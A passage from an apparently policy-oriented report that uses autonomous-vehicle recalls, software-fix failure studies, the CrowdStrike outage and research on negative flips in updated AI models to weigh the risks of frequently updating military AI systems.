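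The 20 crashes are harder to interpret, because nobody outside Tesla knew how far the repaired cars had driven. NHTSA asked the company for weekly mileage with Autopilot on and the remedy installed, with Autopilot on and no remedy, and with Autopilot off. Dividing crashes by miles would allow the agency to compare crash rates with and without the remedy, but 20 crashes are too few for a precise comparison. Given chance variation, that count is consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 12 to 31. Even if unrepaired cars would have had 30 crashes over the same distance, the agency could not be confident that the remedy had helped.

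Tesla also kept changing the software while NHTSA was evaluating it. It adjusted the sensitivity of the new monitoring and sent out updates outside the recall to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes. If crashes then fell, nobody could easily tell which change was responsible. NHTSA asked Tesla for the expected and actual crash reduction from each of these updates. Any force that updates its weapons every few weeks will have the same trouble.

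The inquiry appears to be still open more than two and a half years after it began. The remedy has reached nearly every car, but not quickly. Tesla had installed it on 94 percent of them by July 2024, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). By January 2026 the share was 98.8 percent, but Tesla's exposure window was still open after two years because 23,728 cars lacked the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

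### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Because it owns the fleet, it can update every car without waiting for customers to agree. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating after one of these cars failed to stop properly for a school bus in Georgia that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, signals that children may be crossing the road.

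A software update had caused the problem. Waymo's cars had long had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then drive on. Waymo did not deploy the release broadly until mid-September, and the first known violation occurred on September 22, after weeks of limited use without one.

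Engineers found the cause in October. On October 30 a Waymo safety committee ordered an urgent fix, and the company installed it on all affected cars between November 5 and November 17. Waymo updated the last car 56 days after the first known violation, and installation took 12 of those days. Even with instant installation, the fleet would have been exposed for 44 days while Waymo noticed the problem, traced it and tested a correction. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on December 10, more than three weeks after the fix reached all of them.

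Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do. But the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more violations in November, after Waymo had told it about the update. Some of those cars may not have been updated yet, since the rollout took until November 17. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the district listed 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just walked in front of it was still in the road.

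None of these violations led to a collision. Atlanta's schools had recorded six more, for a total of 25 in the two cities. If one illegal pass in nine ended in a collision, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 25 passes. The lack of collisions is reassuring, but 25 passes are too few to show that the behavior was safe.

### The wrong answer from Michigan

The violations continued into 2026. On the morning of January 12, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal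 agency that investigates transport accidents. Two days later, another Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route.

The November fix was meant to keep cars from moving off again, and on January 12 the car did stop and wait. It failed because its software could not reliably identify what was ahead and the worker who was consulted gave the wrong answer. Better recognition software might have made the consultation unnecessary, but the most direct correction would be to retrain the workers or stop their answers from releasing a car in front of a bus. The Army had a similar problem with Patriot, whose new software demanded more skill than its crews had. A military that relies on a human to approve a weapon's uncertain decisions would need to test the human's answers as carefully as it tests the software.

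Human drivers passed the same bus in five other vehicles that morning, four of them while the Waymo car was still waiting. Waymo's claim to outperform people may well be true, but counts of violations alone are not enough to check it. That would also require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers had each met.

### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the school bus remedy had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the fix was on every car. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the agency's filing, adds that the total number of incidents is not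 public. It also reports Waymo's reply that its cars have received no citations for school bus violations since March.

The fix could have prevented many violations even though most of the incidents came after it. The fault was widespread for about nine weeks before Waymo finished correcting it, and roughly 36 school weeks then passed before NHTSA opened the query. Suppose there was one violation a week before the fix, and the fix prevented two thirds of them. There would be nine violations before the fix and 12 after it, so 57 percent would come after. That share would be higher if the fleet grew, or if schools and parents had learned to watch for Waymo cars.

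The fix did not end the violations, and NHTSA took almost a year to begin a formal inquiry into why. Waymo's critics and defenders both lack the data they need, which is the rate of violations per stopped bus before and after November 17.

Observers outside the company supplied much of the evidence. Waymo found the first violation through its own monitoring, but many school buses carry cameras that record any vehicle passing the stop arm, and Austin's school district collected the footage and complained. When a weapon strikes the wrong vehicle behind enemy lines, there may be no outside observer. Any footage will probably come from the weapon itself, and the people who might complain are in enemy territory.

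### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's attempts to keep its cars out of freeway work zones failed more clearly. On April 11, 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp into a planned work zone, and on April 19 five more cars did the same. The company restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Some had failed to recognize the work zone or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

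Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles. In the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it promised software improvements but gave no date. The amended version (2026) states that Waymo updated every car between June 16 and June 29. The new software was better at recognizing work zones, gave them priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway service on June 25. The recall covered software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for years before the cars met the conditions that exposed it.

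On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, one tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on another freeway, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. A spokesperson told the public broadcaster KQED that these incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions for the May failures (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

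Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways in the five of its 13 operating areas where it had offered freeway rides, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (2026). On November 19 it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on the remedy. It filed a second recall the same day after a collision at an intersection, where a car had followed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo had finished the update for the second recall on November 6.

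The April measures and the June software had therefore both failed to keep the cars out of work zones. The June software may have made the problem rarer. Thirteen cars entered closed lanes or ramps in the five weeks from April 11 to May 18, and only three are known to have done so in the 19 weeks after service resumed. But Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove or how many work zones they passed in each period, and some incursions may not have been made public.

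Cars running identical software can all make the same mistake. Of these 16 incursions, 15 happened on just three days, because several cars came to the same closure and drove into it. Seven human taxi drivers making the same wrong turn into a work zone on one day would be an extraordinary coincidence. If weapons shared the same software, a whole unit could attack the same wrong target before anyone had time to report the first mistake.

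Waymo could stop all freeway trips within about a day and send its taxis along ordinary streets instead, so passengers lost some time but kept the service. This let it suspend a dangerous function with little disruption while engineers worked on it. Most armies may not have that option, because a drone that cannot safely operate near civilians might have no other route to its target.

### Koopman's objection to quick fixes

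After the June recall, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in the safety of automated vehicles, described a pattern in Waymo's response to failures involving school buses, work zones and flooded roads. Each time, he argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the company applied a quick fix, kept operating and then had more incidents, and it issued a recall only after prominent news stories. He thinks a company that put safety first would have started investigating and considered standing down after the first work zone incident, without waiting for five more.

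On flooded roads, Waymo's cars could slow down and then drive into standing water. The company tightened its weather limits and changed its maps, and NHTSA confirmed that every affected car had these restrictions by April 20, 2026, while the permanent remedy was still in development. Such restrictions are usually safer than retraining, but Koopman replies that they work only if the company knows where the hazards are. A rule against entering mapped work zones doesn't keep cars away from a crew that puts out cones an hour earlier than planned, and a weather rule requires knowing which roads have flooded.

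Koopman also asks whether Waymo's fixes fail because the company relies more heavily on machine learning, since retraining can miss the behavior it was meant to correct. Waymo has not said whether that happened here. However, his list is not a fair sample of Waymo's updates. Quick fixes that work produce no further incidents or news stories, so nobody outside the company knows how many succeeded. Koopman notes that some quick fixes may also have failed without outsiders hearing about it. Only Waymo's full list of fixes and later incidents could show whether his list omits more successes or more failures.

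### Updates that ended investigations

Other remote corrections have satisfied NHTSA. In early 2025 it began investigating nearly 2.6 million Teslas over Actually Smart Summon, a feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone app. The agency closed the case in April 2026, after about 100 reported crashes and no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* gives a higher count but reports that owners had used the feature millions of times, which is fewer than one incident in 12,000 uses.

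Tesla sent out six updates before NHTSA concluded that they had fixed the problem. Proponents of early fielding expect software to improve this way, and the approach was reasonable here because a mistake at walking speed in a parking lot damages a bumper. Six attempts would be much harder to accept if each failure could kill someone.

Tesla also used a remote update to correct a loss of power steering in about 376,000 cars. The fault involved voltage irregularities and stress on parts of a circuit board, but the company could reduce it with software, without replacing parts. A missile crew in the 1960s would have had to wait for a new board. Quartz (2026) reported that NHTSA closed its investigation of the Tesla fault in June 2026.

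The power steering fault had a specific electrical cause, and engineers could measure whether the steering still worked. Waymo's engineers had to get a car to recognize every arrangement of cones, signs and buses it might meet. Tesla's Autopilot remedy had to change how drivers behave. These few cases suggest that remote fixes work best on faults that engineers can state exactly and test directly. Military AI will have some faults of that kind, such as wrong battery calculations or sensor readings, but a weapon that mistakes tractors for tanks has a problem more like Waymo's.

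### Injuries compared with human drivers

Waymo's best defense is that its cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do. The company says they have 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. With a margin that large, a few unsolved problems with buses and cones would not make the fleet more dangerous than the drivers it replaced. If Waymo had waited until its cars could handle every road scene, some of the people it carried would probably have been injured in other cars.

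This is a strong argument for putting an imperfect system on the road, and the school bus violations do not refute it. But the figures are Waymo's own, and they depend on which human drivers the company chose for comparison and where its cars drove. They also average the whole fleet over many software versions, so they cannot show whether a particular update made the cars safer. The average could stay excellent even if a new release made the cars dangerous around children, because stopped school buses are a tiny part of their driving. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and federal investigators have not finished examining why.

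The argument also works better for cars than for weapons. American drivers are involved in enough crashes for Waymo to calculate how many to expect from them over a given distance, and the roads its cars use stay mostly the same from month to month. Good figures for how often soldiers attack the wrong target are much harder to get, and they may not hold in the next campaign. To justify an unfinished weapon by claiming that it errs less than people do, a force would first have to measure how often its crews make the same errors without the weapon.

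## Field studies of software fixes and continuous deployment

Koopman's list of Waymo's failed fixes leaves out the fixes that worked, so it can't show how often fixes fail. Researchers who study ordinary, hand-written software have better records, because open-source projects publish every change and some large companies track their own. The researchers can sample these changes and count how many went wrong. Most of this software cannot kill anyone, so the studies are better evidence of how often fixes fail than of how much harm the bad ones do.

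### How often fixes are wrong

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for faults found after release in four large operating systems: Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system developed over 12 years. Across the four systems, at least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of these fixes were incorrect and affected users. The hardest faults to fix involved the timing of program parts that run at the same time, and 39 percent of the fixes for them were wrong. (Programmers call these concurrency bugs, a term unrelated to concurrency in weapons programs.) A radar that tracks many objects at once could easily have faults of this kind.

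*Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a programmer's blog post, quotes a lower estimate from Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement. Jones estimates that about 7 percent of repairs contain a new defect, rising above 20 percent in very complex and poorly structured programs. He counted only repairs that added a defect, whereas Yin and colleagues also counted those that failed to remove the old one.

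Either kind of bad fix lengthens the exposure window. In the earlier example, an assumed bad-fix rate of 15 percent lengthened the window from 20 days to 23.5. At 7 percent the window would be 21.5 days, and at 24.4 percent it would be 26.5 days. At these rates, bad fixes lengthen the window less than slow detection or delivery can, as long as the new fault is no worse than the old one.

Yin and colleagues also found that 27 percent of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files they were changing. This is weak evidence against letting combat units modify software that a contractor wrote, because we don't know how many of the correct fixes also came from newcomers.

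*Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Academies report on defense systems, warns that software often does not improve steadily during development, because fixes sometimes add defects. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, describes sequences in which the fix for one regression introduced another.

### Rare faults and preventive fixes

In a 1984 study of IBM software, Adams compared installing a fix as a precaution, as soon as the user learns of a fault, with waiting until the fault causes trouble. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) summarizes the main result, which was that a small proportion of the hidden faults caused most of the failures in use. Users therefore gained most from fixes for a few frequent faults, which were found early. Adams concluded that once a program had been through some hundreds of months of use, the typical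 user would do better to wait before installing most of the later fixes, because they could introduce new errors.

Suppose a fault causes a failure once in 5,000 years of running, like the rare faults described earlier, and 15 percent of fixes introduce a new fault. The fix will cause more failures than it prevents if the new faults cause failures more often than once in 750 years (5,000 × 0.15) on average. Fleet size makes no difference, because it multiplies both kinds of failure equally.

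This reasoning works for an accounting program, whose owner can tolerate a fault once before fixing it. It works less well for a weapon that might fire on friendly troops, or one whose rare faults an enemy could learn to trigger. A force would therefore have to rank fixes by how much harm each fault could do and whether an enemy could exploit it, as well as by how often it occurs.

A long list of corrected faults does not show that a program is nearly finished. In two releases of a large commercial system, Fenton and Neil found that the modules where testers had discovered almost all of the faults had almost none in use. Some of the other modules may have had too little testing. A contractor who reports fixing 500 faults has shown that testers did a lot of work, but one can infer little from that number about the faults that remain.

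### How often releases fail

Newer figures measure failed releases instead of failed fixes. DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, defines the change failure rate as the share of releases that need immediate intervention, such as an urgent fix or a return to the previous version. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people. About 36 percent reported a failure rate of 8 percent or less, 26 percent reported between 8 and 16 percent, and 38 percent reported a higher rate. After a failed release, 57 percent usually restored service within a day, but about 15 percent took more than a week.

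The latest figures come from DX, which sells tools for measuring programmers' work, and cover more than 500 organizations from April to June 2026. Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* uses an industry benchmark of 4 percent and reports that many organizations' rates now swing by as much as three percentage points. The benchmark may be lower than DORA's results because DORA asks individuals to estimate their own rates, while DX's customers have chosen to invest in measurement.

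Even if only 4 percent of updates failed, an army that updated a weapon every week would send out about two failed updates a year. At 12 percent, it would send out about six. Neither source reports how serious the failures were. A shopping website with two failed updates a year might lose a few hours of sales.

### Code written by AI

AI now writes much of this software. In Reock's data, its share of new code rose from 24 percent in late 2025 to 52.7 percent by the middle of 2026. Over the past year, the typical change nearly doubled in size, and programmers became less confident that their changes would not break something. Reock thinks AI has amplified existing swings in failure rates. But more than 90 percent of programmers now use AI, so there is no longer a group without it to compare them with.

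Google can make a better comparison because its systems record whether a person or an AI tool wrote each piece of code. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, tracked 3.52 million changes at Google over a year and focused on those in C++, a language common in software that has to run fast. AI-written changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human ones, and reviewers raised almost twice as many objections that programmers had to resolve before submission. Once the changes were in use, however, engineers reversed the AI-written ones about 0.9 times as often as the human ones.

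Google's tests and reviewers apparently caught most of the extra faults before they could do harm. A weapons program with weaker checks might miss more of them. The comparison is also imperfect because programmers may give AI easier tasks, and unnoticed faults don't lead to reversals.

AI may do better at fixing faults than at tidying up code. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, looked for breaking changes, which alter one part of a program in a way that can stop other parts from working with it. They compared about 23,000 file changes by AI agents with 37,000 by people, all in the Python language:

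| Kind of change | AI agents: breaking changes | People: breaking changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Adding features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Reorganizing code | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Routine upkeep | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Programmers sometimes make a breaking change deliberately and update everything that depends on it, so a breaking change is not always a mistake. The agents' confidence ratings were little help in finding the risky changes. The agents rated nearly all of their work between 8 and 10 out of 10, and 3.16 percent of the changes they rated 10 were still breaking.

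*TDAD* (2026) measured regressions directly, by counting the tests that a program passed before an AI agent changed it and failed afterward. It reports that the agent's changes broke 6.08 percent of the tests that had passed. When the agent also received an analysis of which tests its change could affect, the share fell to 1.82 percent, though the agent solved slightly fewer problems. Instructing the agent to work from tests without giving it this analysis raised the number of broken tests from 562 to 799. Better tools can therefore prevent many regressions, but only if someone has written tests that would reveal them.

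The failure rate of AI-written code depends on which agent wrote it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which followed 26,283 accepted changes for 90 days, found that on several measures AI agents differed more from each other than from people. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that reversal rates varied by agent, and that programmers reversed OpenHands's work 34 percent more often than human work. Agents also change every few months, so a military would have to measure the failure rate of the one it uses.

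### How continuous deployment keeps errors cheap

Continuous deployment means releasing small software changes to users often, with automated tests and monitoring. Amazon was making 136,000 releases a day by 2015, according to DORA. At that pace some releases will fail, so engineers try to keep failures small and brief.

Automated tests first run the new version on cases with known answers and block it if something that used to work now fails. Engineers then send it to a small group of users, called a canary, and widen the release in stages, or rings. At each stage they wait and watch the data that devices send back for crashes, false alarms or slow responses. If they see trouble, they roll the affected devices back to the previous version.

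Each step has requirements that a weapon may not meet:

| Step | What it needs | Missile in storage | Drone in daily combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Realistic cases with known answers | Possible, but with little real use to copy | Possible, but enemy tactics make old cases outdated |
| Staged rollout | Plentiful use and tolerable first errors | Almost no use, so flight faults stay hidden | Regular use, but the first error may kill someone |
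| Live monitoring | A connection and quick signs of failure | Self-tests can reveal electrical faults but not a missed target | Crashes are obvious, but wrong targets may not be, and jamming can cut the link |
| Rollback | A good old version and a way to restore it | Usually practical, with time to do it | Practical between missions, but too late for people already hit |

How quickly a fault shows up depends on how often the system is used. By the rule of three, catching a fault that occurs once in 2,000 uses takes about 6,000 uses. A website that handles 10 million requests a day and sends 1 percent of them to the new version would reach that number in about an hour and a half. Fifty weapons that each fire twice a day would take two months, and a missile force that fires five test missiles a year would take 1,200 years.

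An army can get more evidence about a new version without more shooting by running it alongside the old one. The old software would keep control while the new software processed the same camera pictures and recorded what it would have attacked. The new version's first errors would then do no harm, and a drone that looks at thousands of vehicles a week would supply plenty of cases. But somebody still has to determine what each vehicle was, and the method can't show how the enemy would respond to the new version's behavior.

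Continuous deployment suits much of the military software that doesn't select targets. The flight-scheduling program that Kessel Run repaired during the Kabul evacuation was in constant use, its failures were obvious, and its users could report them within hours. Software for maintenance forecasting and supply should be similar.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, failed to use these safeguards on one kind of update. Its Falcon program protects Windows computers by watching for signs of attack. The company released changes to the program's code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it treated the small files that told Falcon which suspicious behavior to look for as data, and sent them to customers without staging so that it could respond quickly to new attacks.

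The fault began in February 2024 with a new version of the code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the new instruction files could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because every test file and the first four files released to customers accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never had to read it.

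On July 19 a new file required a specific value. It passed an automated check designed on the assumption that the program would supply all 21 items. When computers used the file, the program tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike sent the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file. Computers that already had it on disk could crash every time they restarted, because Falcon starts early in the Windows startup process, before they could download the correction. Technicians often had to start these machines in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. By July 29, ten days later, the number of Windows machines running Falcon that were online had returned to about 99 percent of its usual level.

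Several simple checks could have prevented the failure. A test with a specific value in the 21st field would have exposed the fault, as would loading the new file into the real program before release. Even if every test had missed the fault, a staged rollout would probably have contained it. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 percent of its customers' machines and waited an hour, it would have seen those machines stop responding and could have withheld the file from the other 99 percent.

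The four earlier releases gave CrowdStrike false confidence. The company lists their success among its reasons for releasing the July file, but none of those releases had used the broken part of the program. A weapon can likewise succeed on its first hundred missions because none of them includes the situation that makes it fail.

Military software will also have files that look like harmless data, such as lists of enemy radar signals or the settings an air defense battery uses to recognize missiles. Settings of this sort contributed to a Patriot battery misclassifying a British Tornado in 2003. Soldiers will want these files updated fastest because the enemy keeps changing, so there will be pressure to skip the stages. An attacker who took control of the update channel could also deliberately send a bad file.

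After the failure, CrowdStrike added staged releases and automatic checks on the number of items, and let customers choose when to receive the files. It expected to release repairs for older versions of the program by August 9, and meanwhile blocked new files from requesting a specific value in the 21st field. A weapon could avoid being stranded as those computers were by keeping its previous software version in separate memory and switching back automatically if the new one fails to start. This would work for crashes, which the weapon can detect without help, but not for an update that starts normally and then picks the wrong targets.

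### The risk of leaving software alone

In August 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer, Edacheril Matthew, described a security patch that failed. According to Breaking Defense's *Why patching networks against cyberattacks is ‘very scary’*, one of the agency's tools found a previously unknown security hole and alerted the vendor. The vendor issued a patch several weeks later, but another scan showed that it did not work, and the agency had to go back to the vendor before the hole was closed. This single case does not show how often patches fail. The agency could check the patch by scanning again for the same hole, but there may be no equally simple way to test whether a retrained model still mistakes tractors for tanks.

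Other officials at the same event worried more about patching too slowly. AI helps attackers find security holes faster, and vendors are issuing patches at a rate the Pentagon's network managers have never seen. Colin Hankey, a State Department official, said there was no longer time to work out exactly what each patch would do, but asked, "What risk do you accept by not patching?" Early in the war in Ukraine, US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces, considered stopping patches to avoid interrupting its systems. It soon found this untenable and set up a team to review every interruption instead.

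These officials have good reason to reject Adams's advice to leave rare faults alone when the fault is a security hole, because it becomes more dangerous once attackers know about it, while a random fault stays about as rare as it was. Waiting to fix faults that an enemy can exploit is often riskier than fixing them, even if one fix in five is wrong.

Proponents of frequent updates add that many small changes are safer than a few large ones. DORA calls the conflict between speed and stability a myth, because nearly 40 percent of the people it surveyed belonged to groups that did well on both. But another 15 percent worked on stable systems that they updated slowly, so frequent releases are not necessary for stability. Teams that do well on both may also owe their stability to skill rather than to frequent releases.

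Splitting a large release into smaller ones does not by itself remove any faults. Suppose programmers make 100 changes and each has a 1 percent chance of adding a fault. On average, they will add one fault whether they release the changes together or one at a time. The combined release has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one fault, while each small release has a 1 percent chance. The failure rate per release therefore makes the small releases look much safer than they are.

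The main advantage of releasing one change at a time is that when something breaks, engineers know immediately which change to suspect and can undo it without losing the others. Useful changes also reach users sooner. For a weapon, however, each release may need its own safety tests and time out of service, which limits how small a force can make its releases. AI may also be pushing programmers toward larger changes. Tran and colleagues report that the median AI-written C++ change at Google affected 89 lines, compared with 33 for a human-written one.

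Learned models are even harder to update in small steps, because retraining can cause negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the updated one gets wrong.

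## Experiments on updating learned models

Each answer a learned model gives depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, so engineers can't fix a mistake about tractors, for example, by correcting a line of code. Retraining changes many of the parameters slightly, in whatever direction reduces the average error on the training examples.

A toy model with two parameters shows how retraining to fix one mistake can cause another. The model gives a vehicle 3 points for a long thin shape and 2 points for tracks, and reports a tank if the total reaches 3. A wheeled tractor with its loader arm raised scores 3, so the model mistakes it for a tank. Retraining lowers the value of a long thin shape from 3 to 2, which corrects the mistake. A tank in the open still scores 4. But a tank in tall grass, which hides its tracks, drops from 3 points to 2, and the model now misses it. An engineer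 can easily see this trade-off in a model with two parameters, but not in one with millions.

### Negative flips

The missed tank is a negative flip, and the corrected tractor is a positive flip. Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy from 90 to 92 percent, and 3 percent of all cases are negative flips. Out of 10,000 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
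| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The update corrects 500 errors and introduces 300 new ones. Accuracy reflects only the net gain of 200, which could also come from 200 corrections and no new errors, or from 1,000 corrections and 800 new errors.

Researchers report negative flips in two ways:

share of all cases = 300 ÷ 10,000 = 3 percent

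share of the cases the old version got right = 300 ÷ 9,000 ≈ 3.3 percent

The two rates are close here because the old version was usually right. For a weak model they can be far apart.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, showed that flips occur even when nothing important has changed. They compared two image classifiers with the same design and training pictures but different random starting values for their parameters. Both were 78.3 percent accurate, yet on 10.4 percent of the test pictures one was right and the other wrong. Replacing one with the other would therefore cause negative flips on about 5.2 percent of the pictures without improving accuracy. Training minimizes average error, and many parameter settings achieve a low average while failing on different pictures.

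Language models have the same problem. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, changed only the random starting point and found negative flips in 2.3 to 4.2 percent of cases on four tests. They also explain that engineers cannot rely on unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time, because a neural network does not divide into parts with separate jobs.

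### New versions of language models

Those models are primitive by today's standards, but newer ones have negative flips too. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of openly available language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave both versions the same exam questions, math problems and programming tasks, and made each model give its most probable answer so that random variation would not affect the results. Some of their results show how little the change in accuracy reveals:

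| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Negative flips (share of old right answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Grade-school math | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Exam questions | +2.1 | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Exam questions | −0.6 | 29.1% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Harder math | +23.6 | 20.0% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Programming | +18.3 | 25.4% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Harder math | +1.8 | 55.2% |

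The two Qwen results come from the same update and show similar gains in accuracy, but one flip rate is 11 times the other. On the exam questions, the new version got 365 of the old version's 1,245 right answers wrong, and correctly answered about 428 questions that the old version had missed. Those 365 flips are 29.3 percent of the old version's right answers but 12.2 percent of all 3,000 questions, so it matters which rate a contractor quotes.

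The highest rates partly reflect how weak the old models were. The older Mistral model had solved only 449 of at most 5,000 harder math problems. On multiple-choice questions, some of the old right answers must have been lucky guesses, and a second guess would often be wrong. When a strong model does an easy task, fewer of its right answers are lucky guesses. Still, testers who approve a weapon count its right answers without knowing which ones were luck.

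Sheng and Lu also looked for signals that could identify flips while a model is in use. On the exam questions, when the old answer was known to be right, the new model's confidence could be used to tell a flip from an answer that stayed right 82 to 85 percent of the time. Nobody in the field would know that the old answer was right, and without that knowledge the figure fell to between 59 and 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Other signals did better on programming and harder math, but none worked well everywhere.

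Updates can also make larger commercial models worse at a task. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked successive versions of four model families to grade, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answers a search query. They gave each version the same instructions and compared its grades with human ones. With one set of instructions, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced agreement with the human grades from 56 to 36 percent on one set of queries and from 60 to 39 percent on another. With a different set of instructions, the same update improved agreement on both sets of queries. An update can therefore improve a model for one use and make it worse for another, and the supplier cannot test every use.

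The first set of instructions produced a negative flip rate of 28.0 percent. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the older model's correct grades, but agreement fell by about 21 points from 58 percent, so the newer model lost at least 36 percent of those grades. The 28.0 percent must therefore be a share of all cases, which equals about 48 percent of the older model's correct grades. Some of the lost grades may be reasonable disagreements, since people also differ over whether a passage deserves a 2 or a 3.

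Smaller updates did less damage. Google released versions 3.5 to 3.8 of Gemini Flash between May and September 2026, and the update from 3.7 to 3.8 caused flips in only 2.3 percent of cases. This somewhat supports proponents' preference for small, frequent updates, but Yu and colleagues studied only one series of releases, and the later releases may simply have changed less.

Their results also show that rolling back an update can introduce more errors than the update did. Updating Llama 3 to 3.1 made 6.7 percent of cases newly wrong, but going back to Llama 3 made 21.8 percent newly wrong, because it also undid the update's improvements. A commander who rolls back a weapon's software to stop one kind of error may bring back several older kinds, and crews would need to know which ones.

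### When the supplier changes the model

A force that uses a commercial model over the internet may not know when the model has been updated. Suppliers can change the model, its safety filters or the computers that run it while customers keep using the same name and address. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three faults that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. One of them misrouted up to 16 percent of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model, with no change that customers could see in advance.

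They propose letting the customer decide when to accept a new version. The customer writes down what the model must do, then groups tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and blocks any version that falls below the limit in any group. In their example, a programming assistant must pass at least 95 percent of its database tests, format every output correctly and produce no security violations. Checking each group separately reveals losses that gains in other groups could hide in an overall score.

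Chishti and colleagues compared seven Claude models by hand, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Login and database functions mostly stayed stable from version to version, but structured data often changed format, which could break any program that reads it. One model wrote a function in JavaScript instead of Python. A database function that passed every test one day failed a security test the next, although the model's name had not changed. They suspect that the supplier changed the model without notice. Chance could also explain the failure, since repeated runs of the same prompt sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

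The trial is too small to show how often such changes occur, and it used limits chosen by intuition. Separate limits are still a good idea for weapons. A targeting aid could have one limit for missed tanks and a much stricter one for civilian vehicles it reports as tanks. A force can also avoid silent changes by running its own fixed copy of the model, which a weapon with an unreliable connection needs anyway.

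### Forgetting

Retraining a model only on new examples may destroy much of what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If a unit retrains its drones on a month of winter footage, the model may get better at recognizing vehicles in snow but much worse at recognizing them in summer, because nothing in the new training rewards it for keeping that ability.

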